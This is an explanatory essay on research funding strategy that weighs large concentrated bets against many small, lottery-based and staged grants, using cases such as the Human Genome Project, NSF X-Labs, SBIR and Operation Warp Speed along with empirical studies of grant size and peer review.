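The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with a plan to spend about $3 billion over 15 years determining the order of the roughly three billion chemical letters in human DNA. In April 2003, the international team announced that it had finished two years early and somewhat under budget, although it could not sequence about 8% of the genome with the methods of the time. Other scientists filled those gaps by 2022.

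The project's managers could measure progress by counting finished DNA letters and errors. They also split the money among about twenty centres instead of giving it all to one laboratory. As the work grew, the funders concentrated most of the sequencing in a few large centres.

In 1998 Craig Venter's company Celera planned to sequence the human genome with a faster method and private money, and the public Human Genome Project soon brought its timetable forward. Celera also used the public project's data, so its result was not fully independent. But the rivalry gave the public funders a way to check whether their schedule was too slow.

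Public money also affected the research that followed the sequencing. The public project posted its data quickly for anyone to use, while Celera restricted use of its own. In a separate study, Williams found that these restrictions reduced later research and product development on the affected genes by about 20% to 30%. The value of a large bet can therefore depend on who may use the result as well as how soon it arrives.

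The European Union's Human Brain Project began in 2013, with a planned budget of about €1 billion over ten years. It grew from a proposal by the neuroscientist Henry Markram, who had argued that a supercomputer could simulate an entire human brain. Many neuroscientists thought that nobody knew enough about the brain to do this. In 2014, after the leaders dropped much of the work on thinking and behaviour from the core plan, hundreds of scientists signed a letter criticising the project's direction and management.

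A mediation panel largely agreed with the critics, and in 2015 the project replaced its three-man executive committee, which included Markram. It moved towards building databases and computing tools for other researchers. By the time it ended in 2023, it had cost about €600 million and produced a detailed brain atlas, a shared research platform and thousands of papers, but it had not simulated a human brain. Much of this work was useful, but if European governments had wanted an atlas and a platform from the start, they could have chosen a different team and probably a different structure.

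A better warning sign than the critics' opposition was that nobody could say how much of a brain simulation the project had completed in a given year, or what half of one would be worth. Many biologists had also opposed the Human Genome Project, fearing that it would take money from smaller grants and produce mostly useless data. But a tenth of the genome was already useful to people studying the genes in it. The genome project also had a plausible route to completion, because sequencing already worked and mainly had to become cheaper, whereas simulating a brain required scientific understanding that nobody yet had.

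### The US government's new laboratories

In December 2025 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced Tech Labs, a plan for independent research organisations to work on technical bottlenecks that university and company laboratories cannot easily solve. NSF launched the programme in May 2026 as X-Labs, with up to $1.5 billion over ten years.

The idea came partly from Caleb Watney, a co-founder of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. In August 2025 he proposed 25 such laboratories, each with $10 million to $50 million a year for seven years, according to the American Institute of Physics. NSF's version offers similar annual sums but doesn't promise them for as long.

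According to R&D World's *NSF's $1.5 billion X-Labs initiative promises flexibility, but leaves key questions unanswered*, X-Labs teams first receive up to $1.5 million for nine months of planning. Those that NSF selects then get $10 million to $50 million a year for two to three years, and can receive the same again after another decision. Senior staff must work on the project full-time once the main research begins. NSF also requires the teams to be institutionally independent, so a university can't qualify by renaming one of its departments.

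The whole budget would pay for five laboratories of the largest size and longest duration, at about $300 million each, or 37 of the smallest size and shortest duration. NSF started with two topics, scientific instruments and quantum systems. In September 2026 it added AI for physical systems and previewed two more, which would make five topics. If the laboratories are large, there may be only one for each topic.

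The planning stage probably does little to discourage risky research, because NSF will judge plans before the main research begins. The decision two or three years later matters more. A team that expects to lose all its funding after a failed first attempt has reason to push for milestones it knows it can meet when it negotiates them with NSF. The effect on risky research depends largely on whether NSF will count a well-run experiment with a negative result as progress.

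R&D World reported in the summer that NSF had not yet written the criteria for moving from planning to research. Officials defended the lack of detail as flexibility, and it makes sense not to impose the same rules on a microscope and a quantum network. But Manso's argument depends on the funder committing to its terms early, because a team can't rely on NSF to tolerate failure if it doesn't know how NSF will judge it.

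X-Labs has no scientific results yet because the first planning awards were not due to start until December 2026. Results on other topics will take longer. CU Boulder's guide for its applicants, *NSF X-Labs Initiative*, lists a deadline of 8 February 2027 for proposals on AI for physical systems.

NSF's Regional Innovation Engines fund coalitions of universities, companies and local organisations. NSF says that its first $135 million, spread over nine coalitions, attracted more than $2 billion in matching commitments. Some of that money might have gone into research anyway, and NSF still needs to show what the coalitions discovered or built. In 2026 it chose twelve more coalitions, each of which will receive $15 million over two years and could receive up to $160 million over a decade if it meets its milestones.

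### How large bets go wrong

A leader who is given freedom by a funder can pursue a mistaken plan for a long time. Scientists inside the Human Brain Project could see problems with its direction, but the leadership changed only after a public revolt. DARPA limits this risk by replacing its programme managers every few years, so that nobody has to defend the same programme for a decade. However, a good manager may leave before a long project is finished. A funder could instead give an outside board the power to replace the leader and keep the team.

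Sunk costs make large projects hard to stop. Money already spent should not affect the decision to continue, but the people who spent it rarely want to admit that it achieved nothing. Suppose a funder has spent $80 million of a project's $100 million budget, and the project needs another $60 million for a 50% chance of a result worth $100 million. The funder should stop, because it would be paying $60 million for an average return of $50 million. If the project needed only $40 million more, the funder should continue, even though the total would be 20% over budget.

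The arithmetic is simple, but the funder usually has to get the numbers from the team that wants the money. Nor can the funder decide whether to stop a project from past overruns alone, because some projects that run far over budget still succeed. The US Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator in Texas, in 1993 after spending about $2 billion on it. The James Webb Space Telescope also ran far over budget, and a congressional committee proposed cancelling it in 2011. NASA finished it for about $10 billion, and it has been a great scientific success since its launch in 2021.

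A funder that backs only one team also has little to compare it with. If the team is two years late, the funder may struggle to tell whether the problem is harder than anyone expected or the team is not very good. The funder can ask outside experts, but in a small field many of them will be friends or competitors of the team.

NSF is keeping more teams in competition in another programme. MeriTalk's *NSF Adds 5 Teams to Quantum Virtual Lab Design Competition* (2026) reports that nine teams are designing quantum technologies, and that NSF will choose which to take further. The five newest teams each receive $4 million over two years. NSF expects to pick the first teams for the building stage later in 2026, when these five will be only months into their design work. The projects range from sensors to networks, so they aren't direct substitutes, but NSF can at least compare some of the designs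 before it pays anyone to build.

Design competitions won't reveal problems that appear only during construction. To find those, the funder would need to keep a second team working alongside the main one. If the work has a high minimum cost, this may nearly double the funder's spending. If a small team can test the most doubtful assumption cheaply, the funder can learn a good deal without paying for a second full-scale project.

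## Many small speculative grants

A funder that can't tell which team to back can make many small grants instead. This makes most sense when reviewers cannot predict which ideas will succeed, when a few successes account for most of the value, and when extra money does less for a group that already has plenty. Scherer and Harhoff's data support the second condition, at least for inventions. Researchers have tested the other two on hundreds of thousands of ordinary grants, with less clear results.

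### Hits-based giving

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, described its approach as "hits-based giving". If the expected value was high enough, it would support work that was more than 90% likely to fail. For example, it would consider a $1 million grant that was certain to prevent 500 premature deaths as promising as one of the same size that had a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and otherwise achieved nothing.

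Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the statement, thought this meant giving up some practices that work well for other funders, such as requiring strong evidence or deferring to expert opinion. He wanted as few people as possible to make each decision, because compromises among many people tend to be reasonable but are unlikely to be extraordinary. He also preferred to back strong leaders with few conditions.

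None of this requires small grants. Backing a strong leader with few conditions is close to the definition of a large bet, and expected value doesn't depend on how many grants a funder makes. One of Karnofsky's examples is Katharine McCormick. Drawing on a history of the contraceptive pill, he describes her as the only funder of crucial early research behind it. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, a more recent statement of the policy, cites several large grants to David Baker's protein design laboratory, starting in 2017. Baker was already a leader in his field and shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2024.

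In practice, nobody can estimate a small chance of success very well. If a funder believes a project has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths but the true chance is 2%, the grant will prevent 100 deaths on average instead of 500. Coefficient Giving suspects that its estimates are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, and accepts this as a practical reason to favour safer grants in some cases.

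Lists of famous hits have the same bias as lists of famous prizes. Coefficient Giving also mentions disappointments, including work on gene drives against malaria that has not yet saved lives, and science projects that finished without advancing their fields. But a few examples of successes and disappointments don't show how often the approach works. *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* proposed a study to find out and offered $1,500 to anyone who carried it out.

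### Whether larger grants buy more

Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, followed 374 Canadian researchers who held grants from the country's main funder of natural science. They compared the money each person received over four years with the papers that person published and how often other scientists cited them. They assumed that impact *I* depends on funding *F* in this way:

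I = a × F^b

If b is 1, doubling a grant doubles its impact. If b is below 1, the funder gets more impact by dividing the money, because two half-sized grants have 2^(1−b) times the impact of one full-sized grant. The table gives their estimates of b and the implied change in output from splitting each grant in two.

| Field | b for papers | Effect of splitting | b for citations | Effect of splitting |
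|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal biology | 0.40 | +52% | 0.76 | +18% |
| Chemistry | 0.84 | +12% | 1.14 | −9% |
| Ecology and evolution | 0.39 | +53% | 0.73 | +21% |

The results for papers favour small grants, clearly so in the two biological fields. The results for citations are weaker because none of the three estimates differs significantly from 1. Funding explained at most 28% of the variation between researchers on any measure.

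Fortin and Currie found that two researchers with average funding can be expected to produce a more cited best paper than one researcher with twice the average. This matters because people who favour large grants might care about the best paper, not the total. The better-funded researcher's best paper would be expected to get 58% more citations than the best paper of either of the other two, but 14% fewer than the better of their two best papers. Researchers with the same funding differ so much that adding a second person improves the expected best paper more than doubling the first person's budget.

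The comparison is observational, and the funder probably gave more money to people it already thought were better, which would make large grants look more effective than they are. Fortin and Currie also found that researchers whose grants increased in the next four years did not publish more on average, which is harder to explain by differences in talent. But these were all small operating grants, far below the $700,000 a year at which productivity levelled off in an earlier analysis of NIH grants. The results are little help in judging whether a $50 million institute is a good idea.

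In *The effectiveness of Japanese public funding to generate emerging topics*, Ohniwa, Takeyasu and Hibino (2023) used a much larger sample, 182,810 Japanese grants in medicine and the life sciences, and a more direct measure of new ideas. For each grant, they counted how often the lead researcher's papers carried "emerging keywords", subject terms whose use was growing unusually fast. They called a keyword highly successful if its use grew at least tenfold over the next ten years and passed 100 appearances.

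Researchers with larger grants generally produced more emerging keywords, but grants of less than 5 million yen (very roughly $45,000) produced the most per yen. The number of highly successful keywords per researcher rose with grant size until about 50 million yen and then fell. The most cost-effective grant categories were mostly small ones open to people without outstanding publication records.

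Measuring output per yen this way can overstate the advantage of small grants, because it credits them with papers that would have been published anyway. Suppose a scientist will publish six papers without a grant. A $50,000 grant would add one paper, and a $500,000 grant would add twelve. Dividing total papers by grant money makes the small grant look about four times as productive, but the large grant adds slightly more papers per dollar, 2.4 per $100,000 compared with 2. The Japanese grants did not pay the lead researchers' salaries, so many of these researchers would have published something without a grant. Ohniwa and colleagues also acknowledge that they counted only the lead researcher's papers, which may understate what large teams achieve.

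### The case for larger grants

*Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen, 2019) reviewed 92 papers on the subject. Most of the empirical studies found that returns level off or diminish above a grant size that varied by field and country. The literature as a whole leans heavily towards spreading money, but 28 of the papers were opinion pieces, editorials and similar items, and only 24 tested how grant size relates to performance. More than half of the literature covers the United States and Canada, and nearly half covers medicine.

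The review also reports findings in favour of concentrating funding. Studies of centres of excellence, which give one group substantial long-term support, generally found that the research benefited. Large, stable grants can pay for expensive equipment, make it easier to recruit good people and let a group change its plans. The study of Howard Hughes funding, which combines money with patience, also supports concentration. Diana Hicks and Sylvan Katz observe that funders spread money more evenly than scientists' output would justify, and think the most productive people should get more.

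*Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* adds that small groups often lack the critical mass of scientists needed for their exchanges to lead to something new. This is the same threshold argument made for large bets. Returns could still diminish above the threshold, in which case the best grant is just large enough to get the group past it. Fortin and Currie saw signs of a threshold at about $16,000 to $25,000 a year, but had too little data to be sure.

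The reviewers said in Research Professional News that their results were "not clear-cut". The evidence is good enough to make a funder wary of giving a third large grant to a biologist who already has two. It is much weaker on whether to build a new kind of laboratory, because few of the grants in these studies were for similar projects.

### What citations per dollar can miss

Citations are a poor measure of the rare successes that hits-based giving is meant to find. Ohniwa and colleagues cite research showing that highly novel papers tend to appear in less prestigious journals and take longer to attract citations, although they eventually attract more. A study that counts citations for only a few years will therefore undervalue these papers.

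Breakthroughs may also be too rare for a study to capture. If one researcher in 10,000 makes a discovery that transforms a field, a sample of 374 researchers has a 96% chance of including none of them. Fortin and Currie's "high-impact" papers were roughly the most-cited 5%, a much less demanding standard than transforming a field.

Suppose one way of spending a budget produces 100 useful papers, each worth one unit, and a 1% chance of a discovery worth 10,000 units. Another produces only 80 papers but has a 2% chance of the discovery. The second is worth 280 units on average and the first 200, but the first would look better in a study of papers per dollar. The second could just as easily be many small grants as a few large ones. Fortin and Currie think small grants have the better chance of a discovery, because each additional grantee is another experiment.

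The Japanese data on highly successful keywords partly address this problem, because these keywords include terms connected with Nobel-winning work, such as "apoptosis", the programmed death of cells. But keywords used in hundreds of later papers are still far more common than Nobel Prizes, and a researcher can get credit for using a keyword early without having made the discovery behind it.

### Whether reviewers can pick winners

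Danielle Li and Leila Agha published the most encouraging evidence for peer review in 2015. They studied 137,215 research grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. Each application had a percentile score ranking it against others the same panel had reviewed, and lower scores were better. They compared grants from the same panel and year, controlling for each applicant's publications, previous grants, career stage and institution. A score about ten points worse was associated with 7% fewer papers, 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer patents building on the work.

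Their results are even more favourable to reviewers for highly cited papers. The same ten-point difference was associated with 19% fewer papers among the most-cited 1%, and their estimates imply about 22% fewer among the most-cited 0.1%. This pattern should not have appeared if big successes were completely unpredictable.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because NIH now rarely funds anything worse. Within this group, the score explained about 1% of the variation in citations. Given one grant from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, choosing the one with the better score would identify the more-cited grant about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.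 Of the grants with a perfect score, 17% produced no citations.

These findings are compatible. In Fang and colleagues' sample, each point on the score corresponded to about 10 citations, so a ten-point difference corresponded to nearly 100. But individual grants typically differed by about 600 citations from what their scores predicted. It would be wasteful for a funder making thousands of awards to ignore the scores, because an average difference of 100 citations is a substantial gain at that scale, but they are almost no help in choosing between two good proposals.

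Some of the remaining disagreement comes from the choice of sample. Scores predict less within a narrower range because the proposals differ less. Fang and colleagues also did not adjust for the year of the award, and point out that this might have created part of the correlation. Citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004, while tougher competition meant that later grants had better scores. Li and Agha avoided this problem by comparing grants within the same year, and still found a relationship between scores and citations.

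Neither study can show how rejected applications would have turned out, because many of those projects never happened without the money. Both also rely on citations, which have the problems described above.

Reviewers may also mark down unusual ideas. Kevin Boudreau, Eva Guinan, Karim Lakhani and Christoph Riedl tested this in a 2016 study. They ran a real grant competition at a medical school, assigned proposals to reviewers at random and hid the applicants' names. The 142 reviewers each scored 15 proposals, for a total of 2,130 reviews. The researchers measured novelty by counting how many pairs of a proposal's subject terms had never appeared together in earlier papers. Highly novel proposals got lower scores, and reviewers were also harsher on proposals close to their own field.

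The random assignment makes this strong evidence that the penalty exists. It doesn't show that the penalty is a mistake, because the study did not follow the proposals to see which would have worked. Most strange ideas are wrong, and a reviewer who gives them low scores may be right on average. But a funder looking for the exceptions can give proposals that divide reviewers a second look, as ARPA-E's managers seem to do. It can also pay for a cheap first phase and judge again once there are results, as American small-business grants do.

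### Short applications

The time researchers spend applying for a small grant can be worth more than the grant. Danielle Herbert and colleagues estimated that Australian researchers spent about 550 working years on proposals to the country's main medical funder in 2012, an average of 34 days per proposal. About one proposal in five succeeded, so researchers spent roughly 170 days on proposals for each grant awarded. At $500 a day, that time is worth $85,000. This is tolerable for a $1 million grant but exceeds the full value of a $50,000 one, so a funder that wants to make small grants needs a much shorter application form.

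Patrick Collison, Tyler Cowen and Patrick Hsu started Fast Grants in April 2020 to fund research on COVID-19. The application form took less than half an hour to complete. The first applicants heard back within 48 hours, though later rounds took up to two weeks. The programme gave out more than $50 million in over 260 grants of $10,000 to $500,000, with an average close to $200,000. Among other work, it helped pay for a saliva test developed at Yale.

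In the organisers' survey of recipients, 64% said the work would not have happened without the grant, and another 32% said the money had sped it up by a few months. Recipients had good reason to give their funders favourable answers, and the organisers did not compare them with rejected applicants. But their answers are plausible for the spring of 2020, when many ordinary funders were slow and a few months mattered a great deal.

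It is less clear how well the method works at other times. Reviewers could decide quickly because everybody was working on the same disease and many applicants already had laboratories, staff and a track record. A reviewer learns much less from a half-hour form when the applicant is unknown and the theory is odd. Short forms also take little effort to fill in badly, so a permanent programme would probably attract many more weak applications.

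### Letting individuals give the money away

In *regranting*, a funder divides its budget among people who know a field and lets each of them make grants. The Hypothesis Fund, an American non-profit, has a similar system. It takes no applications and relies on working scientists to scout for early ideas among other researchers.

The main attraction is that a proposal needs only one supporter. Suppose ten people each have a 10% chance of liking an unusual idea, and their opinions are independent. If any one of them can fund it alone, the chance that somebody does is 65%. If they sit on a committee and at least six have to agree, the chance is about 1 in 7,000.

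The same arithmetic applies to bad ideas. A small grant to a useless project wastes little money. But some projects could do harm, for example by making a dangerous virus easier to produce, and it's a serious problem if one person can fund such a project after nine others have turned it down. A funder can deal with this by keeping a veto over risky projects, though this slows grants down somewhat.

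Regranters also tend to fund people they know. Karnofsky defended a similar practice in 2016 because he thought refusing advice or proposals from friends would exclude some of the people whose judgement he valued most. He preferred to disclose connections and look hard for opposing views. Li's separate work on NIH gives this position some support. It found that reviewers favoured applicants whose research was related to their own but were also better at judging it, and that the benefit of expertise tended to outweigh the bias. However, NIH reviewers work in panels with conflict-of-interest rules, and a regranter with a private budget may have neither.

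There is little evidence on regranting itself. A fair test would assign similar applicants to regranters and to a committee and follow both sets of projects for years. The record so far is mostly lists of grants, which don't show whether the regranters found people a committee would have missed.

### Drawing lots

If reviewers can reject poor proposals but can't rank good ones, a funder might as well choose among the good ones at random. Fang and Casadevall argue for this "modified lottery" in *Research Funding*. With Bowen, they had suggested that NIH reviewers only identify the top 20% of applications, and that the agency then choose among those at random or according to its own priorities.

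Funders have tried several kinds of lottery. The Swiss National Science Foundation may draw lots among proposals right at the funding line. New Zealand's Health Research Council uses a lottery for its Explorer Grants, which are meant for unconventional ideas. In 2022, the British Academy began a trial with its small research grants that gives every proposal that meets a quality threshold the same chance of funding.

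Most results so far are about applicants. In a survey published in 2020, 63% of Explorer Grant applicants accepted a lottery for those grants, but only 40% wanted one for other kinds. The British Academy reported that its awards went to a wider range of institutions and ethnic groups after it introduced a lottery. In 2025 Finn Luebber and colleagues reported on a German funding scheme that drew lots before peer review, so that fewer people had to write full proposals. Drawing lots first was associated with a higher share of women and a lower estimated cost, but they compared different funding rounds, so other things may also have changed.

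A lottery doesn't necessarily help unusual ideas. If reviewers mark down novel proposals, many will score too low to enter the draw. A funder that wants to support them has to set a low threshold and accept more weak projects, or tell reviewers to reject only proposals that are clearly unsound.

Valvassori Bolgè (2026), in *Optimal Large-Contest Design*, gives a different reason for lotteries. In his model, many identical applicants decide how much effort to make, and the funder wants as much total effort as possible. Say a grant is worth $100,000 to an applicant, the funder can pay for a fifth of them, and the cost of effort rises with its square. If the best performers win, a fifth of the applicants will each make an effort that costs them $100,000, and the rest will stay out. If the funder instead sets a threshold that costs $20,000 to reach and draws lots among everyone who reaches it,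 everyone will take part. Total effort is then about 2.2 times as high, because each applicant's first hours of work cost the least.

This holds only if the funder can judge performance accurately. When judgements are noisy, working harder does little to improve an applicant's chances, and a lottery would weaken the incentive further, so the funder should give the grants to whoever scores best. This reverses the usual argument for lotteries, which is that funders can't tell proposals apart.

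The two arguments conflict because they concern different goals. Valvassori Bolgè's model is about getting people to work, and in its basic form everyone's ideas are equally good. In both versions of the example, applicants spend effort worth as much as all the grants combined. That may be fine if the effort is research, but if it is proposal writing, the funder should want less of it, and a lottery that attracts everyone is a poor way to reduce it.

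Lotteries also have the advantage of creating a proper experiment. Winners and losers above the threshold differ only by luck, so a funder can compare them to find out what its money added. In Li and Agha's data, the average grant led to 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574. With that much variation, a funder would need about 1,500 winners and as many losers to have a good chance of detecting a 20% difference in citations. Few lotteries are close to that size, and detecting a difference in breakthroughs would require a far larger trial.

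### Paying for the whole grant at once

In 2025 NIH moved towards fewer, larger commitments. It had usually paid for multi-year grants one year at a time, from each year's budget. That summer the White House budget office told it to spend about half of its remaining money for new grants on projects paid for in full at the start.

Suppose an agency has $500 million a year and makes five-year grants of $500,000 a year. If it pays annually, $400 million goes to grants from earlier years and the remaining $100 million starts 200 new ones. If it switches to paying the full $2.5 million at the start, the same $100 million covers only 40. As the old grants end, it can make 80 new grants the next year, then 120, then 160, and it is back to 200 in the fifth year. Over the first four years, it makes 400 fewer grants than it would have under annual payment. With 1,000 applicants a year, the success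 rate would drop from 20% to 4% in the first year. If the agency used only half of the $100 million for grants paid up front, the rate would drop to 12%.

NIH spent its whole budget in 2025 but made considerably fewer new awards than the year before. The National Cancer Institute, its largest institute, said it could fund only about the top 4% of applications, down from roughly 10% a year earlier. Other disruptions that year make it hard to say exactly how much of the fall the new payment rule caused, but judging by the arithmetic, it could account for a large part.

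Researchers who get the money up front can plan with more confidence, and the agency has fewer bills left to pay from future budgets. The gain in security is limited, because the government can still cancel a grant and recover any unspent money. The winners also receive no more money in total, so the change doesn't help a group buy equipment it couldn't otherwise afford. Meanwhile, reviewers at the cancer institute have to separate applications at the 4th percentile from those at the 10th, which is within the range where Fang and colleagues found that scores barely distinguished one grant from another.

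## Starting small and then scaling up

An agency that pays a whole grant at the start can't easily change its mind. Staged funding lets it see some early results before it commits most of the money. A large bet can have stages too. ARPA-E's managers could end projects early, and part of Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution is conditional.

### Twenty pilots and three projects

Suppose a funder has $20M and a list of twenty ideas, each with a 10% chance of being sound. A full project costs $5M. It succeeds half the time if the idea is sound and never if it isn't. The funder can afford four. If it picks them at random, each has a 5% chance of success, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%.

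Now suppose the funder can first run a $0.25M pilot, which gives a positive result for 80% of sound ideas and 10% of unsound ones. Twenty pilots cost $5M and leave enough for three full projects. An idea that tests positive has only a 47% chance of being sound, because unsound ideas outnumber sound ones by nine to one and so produce slightly more of the positive results. A full project on such an idea has a 24% chance of success, compared with 5% for an untested idea. If the funder pays for up to three of them, the chance of at least one success is about 48%. The funder also spends slightly less, $17.7M on average, because sometimes fewer than three ideas test positive.

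The benefit depends on how good the pilots are:

| Sound ideas that test positive | Unsound ideas that test positive | Chance that a chosen idea is sound | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 63% |
| 80% | 10% | 47% | 48% |
| 50% | 10% | 36% | 35% |
| 80% | 30% | 23% | 30% |
| Pilots carry no information | | 10% | 14% |
| No pilots, four full projects | | 10% | 18.5% |

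Staging helps only if the pilots are informative, because running them means funding three full projects instead of four. They don't have to be very informative here. Funding three projects after pilots is better than funding four without them as long as the pilots raise the chance that a chosen idea is sound from 10% to a little over 13%.

That is partly because the pilots are so cheap. If they cost $0.75M each, there would be money for only one full project, and the chance of success would fall to 23% even with the more accurate test. In some fields a cheap pilot is impossible. If an idea needs a $5M machine before anyone can test it, a $0.25M pilot will make it look unsound even if it isn't. Pilots also take time, which matters a lot if the problem is urgent.

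### Small grants to energy companies

The US government has funded small companies in stages since 1982 through Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR). Companies first apply for a Phase 1 grant to show that an idea can work. About nine months later, the winners can apply for a larger Phase 2 grant. Issues in Science and Technology (2026) gives the current limits as $305,000 for Phase 1 and $2 million for Phase 2. At the Department of Energy in 2013, the limits were $150,000 and $1 million.

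In *Financing Innovation*, Howell (2017) used the department's confidential rankings of applicants to measure the grants' effects. Officials rank the companies in each competition, about eleven on average, without knowing how many will win. A separate office then decides the number of grants, usually one or two. The company that just wins and the one that just misses should be much alike, so a later difference between them is probably due to the grant. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design. Howell found that companies on either side of the cutoff had similar records before the award.

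The small grants had large effects. In an earlier version, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (2014), Howell estimated that a Phase 1 grant raised a company's chance of later getting venture capital from 10% to 19%, and its chance of earning any revenue from 52% to 63%. Her report for the department, *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (2019), adds that winners ended up with about 19% more employees and about 2.5 times as many patents, weighted by citations from later patents. The patent increase was only about 30% when Howell used logarithms, which reduce the influence of a few heavily cited companies.

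Howell thinks the companies used the grant money to build and test prototypes, which let them show investors that the technology worked. One of them, Oscilla Power in Seattle, won a Phase 1 grant in May 2011 to test a generator driven by ocean waves. It raised $1.6 million from venture investors that November, and its chief executive said that the tests had helped. Howell doubts that a grant from the department impressed investors in itself, because a company's rank did not predict how well it later did, so a win gave investors little reason to think better of it.

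The effect on patents was strongest for companies no more than two years old, and it shrank with each grant a company had already received from the department. Seven companies had applied more than 50 times each. Officials call firms that depend on these grants "SBIR mills", and Howell's results support the officials' reluctance to keep funding them.

### The larger second grant

Phase 2 looks much worse than Phase 1. Howell found no statistically significant effect on employment, payroll, revenue or wages. A Phase 2 grant roughly doubled citation-weighted patents among companies that had not won before, but this effect was no longer statistically significant once she included previous winners.

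In 2014 Howell suggested moving money from Phase 2 to Phase 1. In her 2019 report, she calculated that the $112 million the department spent on 111 Phase 2 grants in 2012 could have paid for about 750 more Phase 1 grants, which would have multiplied the programme's effect on patents by about 2.5. But she called this hypothetical "not a policy recommendation", partly because some companies may apply for the small grant only for a chance at the large one.

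There are also good reasons not to conclude that large grants fail. Phase 2 competitions had too few applicants for Howell to compare companies just above and below a cutoff, so she compared all the winners with all the losers. If officials picked the better companies, this method would overstate the grants' benefits, which makes the poor result more striking. But the estimates are very imprecise. For employment and payroll, the margin of error includes an effect as large as Phase 1's.

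The bigger problem is who applied for Phase 2. Some 37% of Phase 1 winners never did, and 19% of these had raised venture capital within two years of the first grant, compared with 8% of those that applied. Companies mostly owned by outside investors were not eligible, and others with private money found the paperwork too much trouble. Howell blames the eligibility rules for this selection in *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, an NBER summary of her research. The Phase 1 grants had worked, but private investors took many of the best companies and the department had to choose from the rest. That may be good for taxpayers, but it makes Phase 2 a poor test of what happens when a funder scales up its most promising projects.

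The European Union copied the American scheme, and its large grants did well. *The Causal Effects of R&D Grants* (Santoleri, Mina and colleagues, 2022) studied 14,904 applications to the EU's SME Instrument from 2014 to 2017. The programme offered most companies between €0.5 million and €2.5 million, which they could apply for without first winning a smaller grant. The paper compared companies on either side of the cutoff, as Howell had done for Phase 1, and found that a grant increased citation-weighted patents by 15% to 31% and more than doubled the chance of raising private equity. In an earlier analysis, the same researchers found that the programme's €50,000 first-phase grants had no effect on company performance.

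So the small grants worked in America and the large ones worked in Europe. The European first phase was about a third of the size of the American one, and Santoleri and colleagues think it was too small and too far from the market to make a difference. It may not have paid for a prototype that investors could learn from. Energy companies may also have found it unusually hard to raise money without a prototype.

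Santoleri and colleagues also checked whether official approval helps by itself. When the budget ran out, the remaining companies that reviewers thought worth funding received a certificate called a Seal of Excellence instead of money. These companies did no better than other unsuccessful applicants.

### Who gets into the first stage

A pilot project can't help a good idea that nobody submits. Howell and three colleagues studied this problem at the US Air Force, which had long run SBIR competitions on narrow topics, such as a replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. After 2018 it also ran open competitions, in which companies could propose anything they thought the Air Force would need.

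NBER reports that winning an open competition, in which companies chose the problem, made a company more likely to raise venture capital and to see the military adopt its technology. Winning a conventional competition had no measurable effect on either. The open competitions attracted younger companies with less history of defence work, which accounts for part of the difference. But open awards also had a larger effect among companies that had applied to both kinds of competition, so the freedom to choose the problem seems to have mattered too.

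### Grand Challenges Explorations

The Gates Foundation moved towards small first grants after trying large ones. Its first Grand Challenges programme, launched in 2003, put $460 million into 45 long-term global health projects, according to Devex, a news service for the aid industry. Tadataka Yamada, who then ran the foundation's global health work, said of its earliest days, "We were giving away money as fast as we could."

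Grand Challenges Explorations followed in 2008. Anyone from any discipline could apply with a two-page form. A first grant was worth $100,000, and projects that showed promise could get up to $1 million more. The Gates Foundation went on to make over 1,160 grants to people in more than 60 countries. Kudymowa and colleagues call the design a hybrid of push and pull, because the first grant pays for effort and the second depends on results.

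The second stage was selective. The Gates Foundation's *Grand Challenges Explorations Phase II Grants Awarded* (2010) announced nine follow-on grants, and 15 more projects advanced in November 2012. Devex expected another announcement to include more than 100 first grants and six larger follow-on grants. The foundation would then be spending about $10 million on new ideas and $6 million on ideas it had already funded, so the money would be split more evenly than the number of grants.

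It is hard to say whether any of this worked. HeraldNet's *After 10 years, few payoffs from Bill Gates' 'Grand Challenges'* reported that none of the Explorations projects had yet succeeded. At the tenth anniversary meeting of Grand Challenges, Harold Varmus, a Nobel laureate who had served on its founding board, asked whether the programme had succeeded and answered, "We don't know." He urged the foundation to evaluate it properly.

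The lack of products is weak evidence of failure. Explorations was only about six years old, and a new drug or vaccine often takes longer than that even when everything goes well. But a funder running pilots should be able to show some evidence sooner, such as whether the projects it chose for larger grants did better than the ones it dropped.

The foundation later began collecting results through Researchfish, an online system in which grantees report their own publications and other outputs. These reports can help it keep track of projects, but they don't show what the same people would have done without the money. The 2016 round drew almost 1,400 applications for 43 first grants (Buchsbaum and Neal, 2016, *Bold Ideas to Tackle Big Problems in Global Health and Development*), so the foundation could have made a better comparison by following the applicants who narrowly missed out, or by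 drawing lots among the good proposals. *Scientific Grant Funding* (Azoulay and Li, 2020) recommends this kind of test for grant programmes generally, along with a diverse portfolio and a tolerance for many failures. A funder that expects most of its projects to fail needs such a test because it can't tell from the failures alone whether it is choosing well.

### Operation Warp Speed

A vaccine typically takes ten years or longer to develop. In May 2020 the US government wanted the first doses of a COVID-19 vaccine by January 2021, and 300 million doses in all, so it had no time to run small pilots one after another. Instead, Operation Warp Speed, run jointly by the health and defence departments, made several large bets at once and promised to buy the resulting vaccines.

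The programme backed six vaccine candidates. According to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by Congress's auditors, officials considered four technologies and deliberately chose candidates that worked in different ways. They picked two candidates from each of three technologies, which made it less likely that all six would fail.

The government had committed about $13 billion to developing, making and distributing vaccines by the end of 2020. The total grew as the government bought more doses, and a later Reuters report carried by Rappler put it at more than $30 billion.

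The companies still tested their vaccines in stages. All of them gathered early data on safety and antibodies from a small number of people before starting large trials. But they ran some phases at the same time and began large-scale manufacturing before they knew whether the vaccines worked, in some cases with the government taking the risk.

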